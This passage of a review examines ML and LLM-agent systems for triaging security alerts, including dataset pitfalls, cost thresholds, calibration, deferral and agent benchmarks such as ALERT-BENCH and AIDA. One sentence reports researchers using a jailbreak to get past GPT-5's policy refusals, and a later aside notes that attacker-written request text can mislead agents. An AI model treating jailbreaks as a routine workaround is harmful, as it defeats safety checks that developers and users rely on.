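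Shuffling also lets a model train on traffic recorded after the traffic it is tested on. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the latest 30%, detection of known attacks fell only slightly, to between 96% and 99.8%, but false alarms rose by about half. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless flows flagged 1.4% to 1.6%, even though all the traffic was recorded within a single week.

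Most test sets also contain far too many attacks. In the versions of the two datasets that Atif and Ali used, attacks make up 4% and 12% of the data. The researchers balanced both to 50% so that they could compare networks fairly. XGBoost's precision on the second network was 76%. If one flow in 1,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.3%. Atif and Ali say that their precision figures are only for comparing models.

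A balanced test can even hide that a detector barely works. Atif and Ali also trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which scored an F1 of 0.66 on the second network although it marked 78% of the harmless flows as attacks. Marking every flow as an attack would score 0.67 on a balanced test.

### Attacks that were absent from training

Security teams worry most about new attacks, but an ordinary test contains none. A stricter test removes one family of attacks from training, such as all port scans (probes for open services), and measures how much of that family the detector catches. Zaro ran this test with six families from the corrected CICIDS2017 data, at a false-positive rate of about 1%, and averaged the results over five runs.

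| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered to evade detection | Unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer neural network | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Isolation forest, trained on harmless traffic only | – | – | 10.5% |
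| Autoencoder, trained on harmless traffic only | – | – | 4.6% |

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added unseen attack families only as a check. The altered attacks proved a poor substitute, since detectors that easily recognised them missed most of the new families. Some researchers use synthetic variants of known attacks for the same purpose, and their results provide little evidence of how well a detector would catch new attacks.

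The averages depend heavily on whether the training data includes attacks similar to the new one. All four supervised detectors caught every unseen distributed flood, probably because ordinary floods were still in the training data. XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password guessing, despite a seemingly good area under the ROC curve of 0.949 for those port scans. Results also varied with which flows happened to be in the training sample. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three.

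Hung got less extreme results on the smart-device data. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, XGBoost caught 99.6% of attacks from known families and 72.4% of those from unseen families, and a random forest caught 80% of those from unseen families. Floods were again easy to detect, while spoofing, reconnaissance and password guessing were much harder.

Both studies probably still overstate how well the detectors work. The unseen families come from the same laboratory network as the training data, and a false-positive limit of 1% is lenient, since it would allow about 10,000 false alarms on the hypothetical day. When Hung tightened the limit to 0.1%, every model missed more attacks.

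### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) helps explain the poor results of the detectors trained only on harmless traffic. Sommer and Paxson asked why researchers had published so much on anomaly detection in networks while hardly anyone used it in practice. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples, while anomaly detection requires finding things that differ from them. A spam filter is trained on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal activity and must treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data cover nearly all normal behaviour, and network traffic varies too much for that.

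They also objected that errors are more serious in intrusion detection than in applications such as product recommendation, that good training data were scarce, and that an operator who learns that some traffic is abnormal still doesn't know what happened. They still saw a place for machine learning, and advised researchers to choose narrow tasks and understand what their systems were actually detecting.

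Recent work has addressed part of this problem, mostly by changing the task. An AI system that learns from analysts' verdicts on earlier alerts only has to find alerts similar to those it has seen, which suits machine learning much better. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2021 system of this kind that caught 99.6% of the most critical class of alerts at one organisation, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Such a system doesn't help with an attack that raises no alert, or one whose alert looks like many harmless ones.

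The objection about normal traffic still stands. Zaro's two anomaly detectors had areas under the ROC curve of about 0.9, so they ranked most attacks above most harmless flows. But to raise an alert at a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack must look stranger than 99% of harmless traffic, which itself includes many strange flows. Results from two standard detectors on one dataset don't show what the best current methods could do, but these two failed for the reason Sommer and Paxson gave.

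Training data have improved more. Microsoft's GUIDE dataset contains 1.6 million real alerts with triage verdicts, from thousands of organisations, but it lacks the details of each investigation. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that covers at least six months and combines verdicts, investigation details and knowledge of the organisation.

### How many systems researchers have tested in working SOCs

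The same survey, from May 2026, gives the best available count of how much of this research has left the laboratory. Starting from 1,842 search results, Ndichu and colleagues selected 119 records, 87 of which form the core of the review. They graded the core studies by where the evidence came from:

| Grade | Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Real SOC data or use in a working SOC | 9 |
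| Tier 2 | Public benchmarks or detailed simulations | 65 |
| Tier 3 | Limited or synthetic data, or no measurements | 13 |

The nine studies are weaker evidence than they appear. Yang and colleagues' alert count at the supercomputing centre measured the problem but didn't test an AI system. Two others are a vendor's trial of its own product and an unreviewed study of a single organisation. The other six are peer-reviewed field tests, but four share authors with the survey, which leaves only two by other researchers. Ndichu and colleagues disclose this overlap and had uninvolved co-authors grade those four papers. None of the 30 studies on combining related alerts into incidents reached the top tier.

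Only one of the 87 studies tested a system in more than one environment, and its second environment was a public benchmark. This matters because a model can learn facts that hold in only one environment. The survey gives the example of a machine whose activity is always harmless in the training data because it is the local scanner. At another organisation, the same behaviour could come from an intruder.

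The grades describe a study's setting, not its quality, and a careful benchmark study can be more informative than a sloppy field test. The survey probably also underestimates recent practice. With a few exceptions, it included unreviewed papers only if they already had ten citations, which excludes much of the newest work, and companies that test AI on their own alerts rarely publish the results. Companies and researchers also seldom publish failures, so the missing results may be no better than the published ones.

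A SOC considering such a system can run a more relevant test on its own records. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on older alerts and testing on newer ones, tracking how performance decays over the following months, and comparing the system with a simple method such as sorting alerts by severity. The weak point is the labels, which are past verdicts by analysts who may have been tired. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert, the test will count a system that also closes it as correct.

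## Turning a score into a decision

A model's score threshold is better set by weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a wasted review. A common default of 0.5 treats the two as equally bad, which few SOCs would agree with.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Reviewing the alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the review is wasted only if the alert is harmless. Closing it unread has an expected cost of p × M. Reviewing is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

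p > F / (F + M)

If a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $300,000, the threshold is 30 / 300,030, or about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, the SOC would spend $300,000 on 10,000 reviews to prevent one attack that costs the same. A SOC can therefore be right to review alerts that are false 99.9% of the time. The formula doesn't account for Axelsson's worry that people stop taking alarms seriously when so many are false.

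The cost of a miss is the hardest number to estimate, because it is the extra damage from closing one alert, not the cost of the whole breach. If the intruder is about to set off five more alerts and the team will catch one of them, closing the first adds little damage. The cost of a false alarm depends on what follows the alert. Automatically disconnecting a machine needs a higher threshold than a $30 review, because a mistaken disconnection does more harm.

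With a threshold this low, even tiny probabilities have to be accurate. A dashboard that rounds to whole percentages shows 0% for both an alert with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000. But closing the first has an expected cost of $300 and closing the second $3, so the SOC should review the first and close the second.

### Checking and repairing probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that one in ten of the alerts it rates at 10% is an attack. Calibration is separate from ranking, because a model whose probabilities are all ten times too high can still rank every attack above every harmless alert.

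Engineers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort alerts into bins by stated probability, calculate the share of alerts in each bin that were attacks, and plot that share against the stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

Two common fixes adjust the scores after training, using labelled alerts that the model didn't train on. Platt scaling passes each score s through an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b chosen to fit the observed outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Neither makes the model better at telling attacks from harmless activity, because the alerts stay in the same order apart from ties.

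Both the check and the repairs work poorly at probabilities around 1 in 10,000. A diagram with ten equal bins puts everything below 10% into a single point, so an error by a factor of 100 can go unnoticed. Narrower bins need many more alerts. Among 100,000 alerts with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a SOC should expect 10 attacks, but chance could easily produce 6 or 15. Counting them would mean investigating all 100,000 alerts, which would cost $3 million at $30 each. In practice, a SOC has to check the model at higher probabilities and trust that it is also roughly right at very low ones.

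### Correcting for resampled training data

One source of error has an exact remedy. Resampling raises the share of attacks in the training data, so the model's probabilities come out too high. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

real odds = stated odds × (odds of an attack in real data / odds of an attack in training data)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts gives an alert a 99% probability of being an attack, which is odds of 99 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, but if only one alert in 10,000 is an attack once the model is deployed, the odds there are 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds for this alert are 99 to 9,999, so the probability that it is an attack is about 1%.

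The corrected 1% is still 100 times the threshold in the example, so an analyst should read the alert. A stated 50% corrects to 1 in 10,000, which is almost exactly the threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 would suit this SOC, but only because its cost ratio happens to match its base rate.

The correction assumes that resampling changed how common attacks are but not what they look like. Randomly discarding harmless alerts meets this condition, while SMOTE, which generates synthetic attack examples, meets it only approximately.

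Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) used such resampling in *Finding Harmony in the Noise*. Working largely at ING Bank, they combined alerts from four security systems at an organisation with over 50,000 employees. Each row of their data held one user's alerts for one day. Only 12 of the 55,627 rows were attacks, so they used SMOTE to raise the number of attack rows to 2,952, or about 5% of the enlarged set. By the formula, correcting a model trained on this set means dividing its odds by 246. A predicted attack probability of 50% then becomes 0.4%, and 99% becomes 29%.

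Their main result, 592 attacks caught with two false positives, is also weaker than it sounds. Nearly all of those attacks were synthetic, and the researchers created them before separating the training and validation data, so closely related examples appeared in both. A later test set contained only four attack rows, all from one staged break-in on one workstation.

### A simulated test of the cost rule

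*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes building the cost rule into the screen that analysts see. The screen would show a calibrated probability, a label for uncertain cases and a recommendation to escalate or close. The paper assumes that a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for escalating an alert at a probability of 1/11, or 9.1%.

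The study compared this display with two others on the UNSW-NB15 data, using a fixed threshold for each in place of a human analyst. The 0.7 threshold represents analysts who escalate an alert only when its uncalibrated score looks high.

| Model | Escalate when | Attacks missed | False alarms | Cost (10 per miss, 1 per false alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | raw score ≥ 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
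| Logistic regression | raw score ≥ 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | calibrated score ≥ 0.091 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | raw score ≥ 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | raw score ≥ 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | calibrated score ≥ 0.091 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

These results illustrate how much a threshold can matter when the model stays the same, but they are not evidence about trust. Chowdhury and Tanvir derived the third rule from the same costs they used to score all three, so it should score best as long as its probabilities are roughly right. With the random forest, the rule that represents misplaced trust even had a slightly lower cost than the baseline.

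The proposed display also has a safety override, which escalates uncertain alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%. The override never changes a decision, because the rule already escalates everything above 9.1%. Finding out how people react to a displayed probability or verdict requires a study with human participants. The researchers have designed one with 40 participants, 15 of them practitioners, but have left it for future work.

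### When there are more alerts than time

The cost rule assumes that the SOC can review every alert above the threshold. Suppose 3,000 of a day's alerts are above a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the team can read only 400. The sensible policy is then to rank the alerts by expected loss, p × M, and read from the top.

If every missed attack costs the same, only the order of the alerts matters, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. If the costs differ, operators also need accurate probabilities. A 0.1% chance of losing a $3 million payroll system is an expected loss of $3,000, while a 1% chance of losing a $10,000 lobby display is an expected loss of $100, so operators should handle the less likely attack first.

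Calibrated probabilities can also show what a shortage of analysts costs. Suppose each missed intrusion costs $300,000, and the 400th alert, the last one the team has time to read, has a 1 in 500 chance of being an intrusion. Reviewing it costs $30 and prevents an expected loss of $600. The alerts ranked just below it are worth nearly as much to review, but the team closes them unread. A manager could use these figures to argue for another analyst.

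*CT0* (2026) describes a transformer model for cybersecurity and shows why Ndichu and colleagues want researchers to compare such rankings with a simple method. The test used 1.59 million alerts from six environments, sorted into 47,064 groups by machine, signature and five-minute period. When there was time to review about a quarter of the groups, the model kept 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, while a simple priority based on alert counts kept 42.4%.

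The model's ranking was much worse than choosing groups at random, which would have kept about a quarter. Its inputs were only signatures and rough counts, which produced 181 distinct descriptions. On average, 260 groups shared each description, and the model could not tell those groups apart.

### Learning when to hand a case over

Ranking alerts makes good use of analysts' time only if they judge the alerts they receive better than the model does. Learning to defer takes this into account. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and models share decisions, describes the method as minimising a combined loss that counts the model's errors on the cases it decides and the human's errors on the cases it hands over.

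The system should therefore defer when a person is likely to do better, rather than whenever the model is unsure. Suppose the model's errors on an alert would cost $50 on average, while an analyst's would cost $10, plus $30 for review time. Deferring saves $10. If the analyst has no more information than the model and would also average $50 in errors, deferring only adds the $30 for review time.

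Many deferral systems run behind another model that screens the cases first. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses this arrangement for fraud, with people reviewing only the cases that an alert model has flagged. Deferral can't recover cases that the alert model missed.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, adapted deferral to SOCs in a system called L2DHF, short for learning to defer with human feedback. It handles an alert in three steps:

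1. Four classifiers together assign a priority: critical, high, medium, low or normal.
2. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system uses the analyst's priority.
3. Otherwise, a second model either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers the alert to an analyst.

The second model learns by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). It gains nine points for deferring a critical alert that the classifiers had mislabelled, and fewer for less serious alerts. It loses five points for deferring one they had labelled correctly. It scores zero for accepting a priority, whether or not the priority is correct.

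Under these points, leaving aside later rewards, it is better to defer an alert that may really be critical once the chance of a wrong label exceeds 5 / (5 + 9), or about 36%. This threshold allows a far higher chance of error than 1 in 10,000. The researchers say the points are adjustable and that they didn't try to find the best values.

The test simulated 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. At an assumed 4.5 minutes per critical alert, the analyst could review ten an hour. The test used records from UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017 as alerts and the datasets' own labels as the analyst's verdicts, so the simulated analyst was never wrong.

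On CICIDS2017, the researchers report a 60% improvement for critical alerts, from an accuracy of 0.624 with the classifiers alone to 1.0. But the 1.0 covers only the alerts that the deferral model had time to process, which were 10% of all alerts and 63% of critical ones. The rest kept the classifiers' priority. Weighting the two groups by size gives an accuracy of about 0.86 for all critical alerts, a smaller gain.

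On UNSW-NB15, the system processed nearly all critical alerts and raised accuracy from 0.841 to 0.977. It also cut deferrals from 16 an hour early in the test to 10 near the end. This setting was easier because the classifiers had labelled every harmless record correctly, so the system could leave those records out. The giveaway counter that Atif and Ali found in this dataset may partly explain that perfect labelling.

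The test couldn't reveal how an analyst's mistakes would damage the system. L2DHF stores each verdict permanently and applies it to every later identical alert. One wrongly closed alert could therefore hide a repeated attack unless someone audits the stored verdicts, as Jalalvand and colleagues suggest.

### Imitating analysts' past decisions

A system can instead predict what analysts would do with each alert and close the ones they would almost certainly close. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes such a system at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many customers. The system predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation.

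AACT relies mainly on counts of recent decisions. For each type of alert, it calculates the share that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It does the same for each user, machine or other item named in the alert, and records how long ago that type of alert last appeared. If analysts investigated 1% of a customer's unfamiliar sign-ins last month, but three of the four alerts about one employee yesterday, a new sign-in alert for that employee would score much higher than usual.

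The counts update within five minutes, so the scores can reflect new events without retraining. The scores are also easy to explain. The analyst's screen shows each score with the rates that contributed most to it.

AACT has had a much more realistic test than L2DHF. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million real alerts and closed 61% of them automatically. To find out what it missed, Sophos sent analysts a sample, drawn from every alert type, of the alerts that AACT would have closed. From that sample, Turcotte and colleagues estimate that the system closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved an investigation.

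AACT's reported error rate is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In a separate six-month dataset, analysts investigated 13% of alerts. If the live share was similar, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts across all customers. In all but two cases, the same incident also raised other alerts that AACT did not close, which illustrates why missing one alert can be far less harmful than missing an attack. However, that count can include only misses that were later discovered.

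The sampling also restores some of the examples that the training data loses when AACT closes alerts. AACT had closed 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts in the dataset, and the researchers excluded these so that the model wouldn't learn from its own output. The exclusion raised the share of investigated alerts in the remaining data to 34%. The odds formula can't properly correct for this, because AACT closed the alerts that looked most harmless rather than a random selection.

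AACT's greatest weakness is that it learns to copy analysts' decisions, including their mistakes. Both of the missed incidents resulted from mislabelled alerts. An analyst's decision to close an alert also combines two judgements, that an attack is unlikely and that it would do little harm. If the machine later starts to hold customer data, the old decisions become misleading even though the probability of an attack hasn't changed. A system that estimates probability and harm separately would need only a new estimate of harm.

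### When the organisation's own criteria change

An address that needed escalation last month may be harmless now because the firewall blocks it. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system designed for such changes. A large language model follows written triage instructions, which the system rewrites to fit analysts' recent decisions.

The system drafts instructions from 100 past alerts of one type. It tries them on small batches, revises them after errors, and tests promising versions on all 100. It selects the most accurate version that escalated every real threat among the 100. If no version did, every alert goes to a person.

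The researchers tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company's SOC, with 150 later alerts of each type. The results are averages over three runs.

| Alert type | Threats in later alerts | Recall on past alerts | Recall on later alerts | Accuracy on past alerts | Accuracy on later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 66 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 63% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | 60 | 100% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
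| Access to stored login secrets | 19 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 54% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Perfect recall on past alerts did not guarantee perfect recall on later ones. For suspicious programs, the chosen instructions caught all 40 past threats but missed about 12 of the 60 later ones. The perfect score in the last row is also weak evidence because it is based on only five threats. A system that catches only 55% of threats would catch all five about one time in 20.

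Accuracy fell for login secrets because the company had introduced new security software and employee applications. About 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier ones. REFINE correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. These errors were the safer kind, because REFINE sent analysts too many alerts but still caught every threat.

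Chen and colleagues propose using fresh alerts to rewrite the instructions when a spot check finds a wrongly closed threat or when accuracy drops significantly. The instructions are only a few thousand words long, so a person can read and edit them before they take effect. The experiments cover one round of learning and one later period, so they don't show how well repeated updates would work.

Someone should probably check the analysts' decisions, because REFINE treats them as the organisation's standard and treats their disagreements as differences in judgement, not mistakes. If overworked analysts start closing alerts they would once have investigated, the next update will reproduce that pattern. Spot checks by the same analysts may not reveal the problem. Staged break-ins, like those at ING, are a more independent check, because the organisation knows they are attacks whatever its analysts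 decide.

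## How AI agents investigate an alert

The triage systems described so far judge an alert by its contents and by analysts' past decisions. When those aren't enough to decide, an analyst searches the logs for more information, and AI agents can now do the same. An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses which tools to run, such as log searches, and reads the results.

### From alert to verdict

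Many of these agents run a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model reads the alert and writes a short note on what it needs to find out. It then writes a search or command, other software runs it, and the model reads the output. This repeats until the model gives a verdict or reaches a limit on searches. For the sign-ins from Lisbon and Warsaw, an agent might look up the employee's earlier sign-ins, see the Warsaw address among them, confirm that the company's VPN uses that address, and close the alert.

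*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a suspected port scan. The agent receives a recording of network traffic and has to identify which machine, if any, was scanning. It runs a traffic-analysis program from the command line, which prints a long list of connections. Because the list is too long to process at once, the model summarises it in five parts, carrying each summary into the next. The list shows one machine trying many ports on another, so the agent names the first machine as the scanner.

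The same researchers had agents judge 135 alerts. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent caught 52 of 55 attack alerts and correctly dismissed all 80 harmless ones, though with a sample that small its true false-positive rate could still be up to about 4%. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, the agent wrongly escalated 34 of the 80 harmless alerts. GPT-5 also returned policy-violation errors on some of the study's incident tasks. The researchers got past these with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety rules), which a SOC could hardly rely on.

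Each alert in this test came with the traffic the agent needed to examine. In a SOC, the agent would have to find the relevant evidence among everything else in the SIEM.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH for this harder task. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were related to the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

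The agent starts with a single alert. It can search for related alerts, look up events involving a user or address, count alerts over time, and check for spikes and rare combinations. It then escalates or dismisses the alert without seeing the correct answer.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The study's other figures imply the counts for ReAct and Self-Refine.

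| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
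| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification did worst and used about 33,000. *Beyond Success Rate*, a cost comparison of security agents, similarly argues that SOC investigations depend more on disciplined tool use than on a large reasoning budget.

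The five methods often missed different attack alerts. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by at least one method would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 14%.

### Why the agents missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues then went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three weaknesses.

The agents tended to dismiss an alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five methods, agents dismissed the alert in 1,148 investigations that found no records, and 211 of those investigations, or 18%, involved attack-related alerts. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole sample, so dismissing alerts at random would have been just as reliable.

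A search can come back empty even when there was an attack, because the agent searched too narrowly or the SOC doesn't collect the relevant log. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queried a web-access log unavailable in that test. Other records showed a web server program creating the attacker's file, but the agent never retrieved them.

Some of the pattern may arise because alerts with little surrounding evidence are harder to judge. But ReAct found no records much more often than Direct-Prompt did, and the two judged about equally well when both found records. Of the 120 attack alerts where that happened, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79.

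The agents became less accurate when they reviewed their own verdicts. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification's corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification erred in the opposite direction, and its review cut the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. For 74 of the 95 verdicts that Self-Refine changed, the review had found no new records, so the model was only rereading what it already had.

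The agents also required no more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, although a wrong dismissal is usually the more harmful mistake. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and three of the other four methods also averaged fewer before a dismissal. There may be less to find about a harmless login, but no method required the agent to search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert.

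### AIDA and its Investigation Ledger

The researchers designed a new system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to fix these weaknesses. It splits the work between four components, three of which are separate uses of a language model with different instructions:

- The Strategist chooses the searches and then commits to a proposed verdict, citing its evidence. It can make five searches per round.
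- The Executor is ordinary software that runs the searches. It notes whether each one found records, found none or failed to run.
- The Adversary checks the proposed verdict against the evidence, without access to the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
- The Judge makes the final decision or orders another round, up to three in all. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation.

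All four write to the Investigation Ledger, a record to which they can add entries but whose existing entries they can't change. If a second round reverses the verdict, the first verdict and its evidence stay on file. Tsegai and colleagues give an example that begins with a minor alert about a successful email login. In condensed form, its ledger contains the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
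| Alert | User rebecca.blake logged in to email from an internal address; severity 3 out of 15 |
| Evidence | Seven successful logins from that address in three minutes; no failed logins and none from outside |
| Strategist's verdict | Attack, confidence 0.95: the logins are too close together for a person and look scripted |
| Adversary's challenge | Strength 0.85: an email program that keeps reconnecting would look the same |
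| Judge's decision | Harmless, confidence 0.90: no evidence of an attack, and the login history is complete enough to close the alert |

The alert was harmless, so the Judge was right to overrule the Strategist. An analyst can follow the dispute in a minute and see that no search confirmed that an email program had caused the logins. This is a weak point because an intruder with a stolen password and a foothold inside the network could leave the same seven entries. The Strategist also stated 95% confidence in a wrong answer, which shows why nobody should read an agent's stated confidence as a calibrated probability.

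On the full sample, AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and missed seven, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the sample, and 12 of those were false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. Empty searches became much rarer. They occurred in ten of the 225 attack investigations, but those ten included four of the seven misses. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

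Investigating each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11. At that rate, handling the 13,800 daily alerts that remained after automatic blocking at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre would cost about $1,500 a day.

### Which parts of AIDA made the difference

To see what each role contributed, the researchers removed roles one at a time and tested the results on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

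| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system caught no more attack alerts than the Strategist alone and raised four fewer false alarms, but it used more than five times as many tokens. Only the comparison with the version without a Judge was statistically significant, so the Adversary may add nothing.

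The main test supports the same conclusion. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had recommended escalating. The Strategist had therefore already picked out all 218 attack alerts before the debate, so the debate did not contribute to the fall in misses from 40% to 3%. The Judge also never requested a second round.

The most likely explanation is in the Strategist's instructions. According to these instructions, an empty search doesn't show that an alert is harmless, and for reconnaissance and scanning, the alert's own text, such as a requested path or the name of an attack tool, is often the only sign of an attack. When that text looks like an attack and the searches find little else, the Strategist is told to prefer escalation.

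This is sensible advice, but it also describes most of the attack alerts in the sample, and the researchers had refined the prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They didn't report a test in which the five simpler methods got the same instructions. A SOC could do that itself before paying for a four-part system. (It should also remember that attackers write some of the text in web requests and can use it to mislead an agent.)

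Performance also depended on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that organisations can run on their own machines, matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952 on the 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, scored 0.098.

### How demanding the test was

Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. One fires when a web server rejects a faulty request, and the other fires when it rejects repeated faulty requests from the same source. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed all others would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false alarms. Its F1 score would have been 0.99, higher than AIDA's, and it would have needed no language model or searches.

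Nobody could have known this in advance, and the filter would probably fail at another organisation, where a broken link might set off the same rules all day. But a sample that a two-line filter can sort almost perfectly provides little evidence that an agent can investigate. Atif and Ali found a similar giveaway, a counter, in UNSW-NB15. The five simpler methods look even worse in this comparison, since they missed at least 40% of alerts that the rule numbers alone would have identified.

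AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts: all three from service scanning and one of the two that recorded the intruder gaining administrator powers. Five alerts are too few for a reliable detection rate, but a SOC would most want to catch the alerts about administrator powers.

These miss rates count individual alerts, but all 225 alerts came from one attack campaign, and 126 of them recorded the attacker guessing the names of web directories. An agent that missed 91 alerts still escalated the other 134, any of which might have led an analyst to the intruder. The 40% miss rate therefore probably overstates the danger of the simpler methods, and AIDA's 3% is weak evidence of how often it would miss a whole attack. Counting the stages of the attack that reached an analyst would be more informative.

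The researchers also tested AIDA on a second scenario from the same collection, with 337 alerts and more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of these alerts, 20 (5.93%) were attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.927. This is better evidence than the main result because the researchers kept the prompts unchanged, though it is based on only 20 attack alerts. AIDA missed one because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and both the Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal.

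### The same error rates at a realistic base rate

Even in the second scenario, attack alerts were far more common than in many SOCs. At the supercomputing centre, successful attacks produced about 0.01% of alerts. AIDA's 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts are a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. If its error rates stayed the same, Bayes' theorem gives the following result for a stream with 0.01% attack alerts:

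| | ALERT-BENCH sample | Stream with 0.01% attack alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,247 | 1,000,000 |
| Attack alerts | 225 | 100 |
| Caught | 218 | 97 |
| Missed | 7 | 3 |
| False alarms | 12 | about 11,700 |
| Precision | 94.8% | 0.8% |

Fewer than one in 100 escalated alerts would be real. To reach a precision of 50%, AIDA could raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 harmless alerts. A sample with 1,022 harmless alerts is too small to show whether any system can achieve that rate.

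A precision of 0.8% might still be useful. Analysts would read about 12,000 alerts instead of a million, and one in every 120 or so would be an attack alert. That rate is well above the cost rule's example threshold of one in 10,000. Among the alerts that AIDA closed, only about one in 300,000 would be an attack alert. A bigger worry than the false alarms is that AIDA might catch fewer than 97% of the alerts from successful attacks, because the 97% figure comes almost entirely from web scans.

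The calculation also leaves out the many failed attacks the centre sees. ALERT-BENCH rewards an agent for escalating scans, so AIDA might also escalate a large share of these failed attacks. If it did, its precision would be far below 0.8% for a SOC that only wants to hear about successful attacks.

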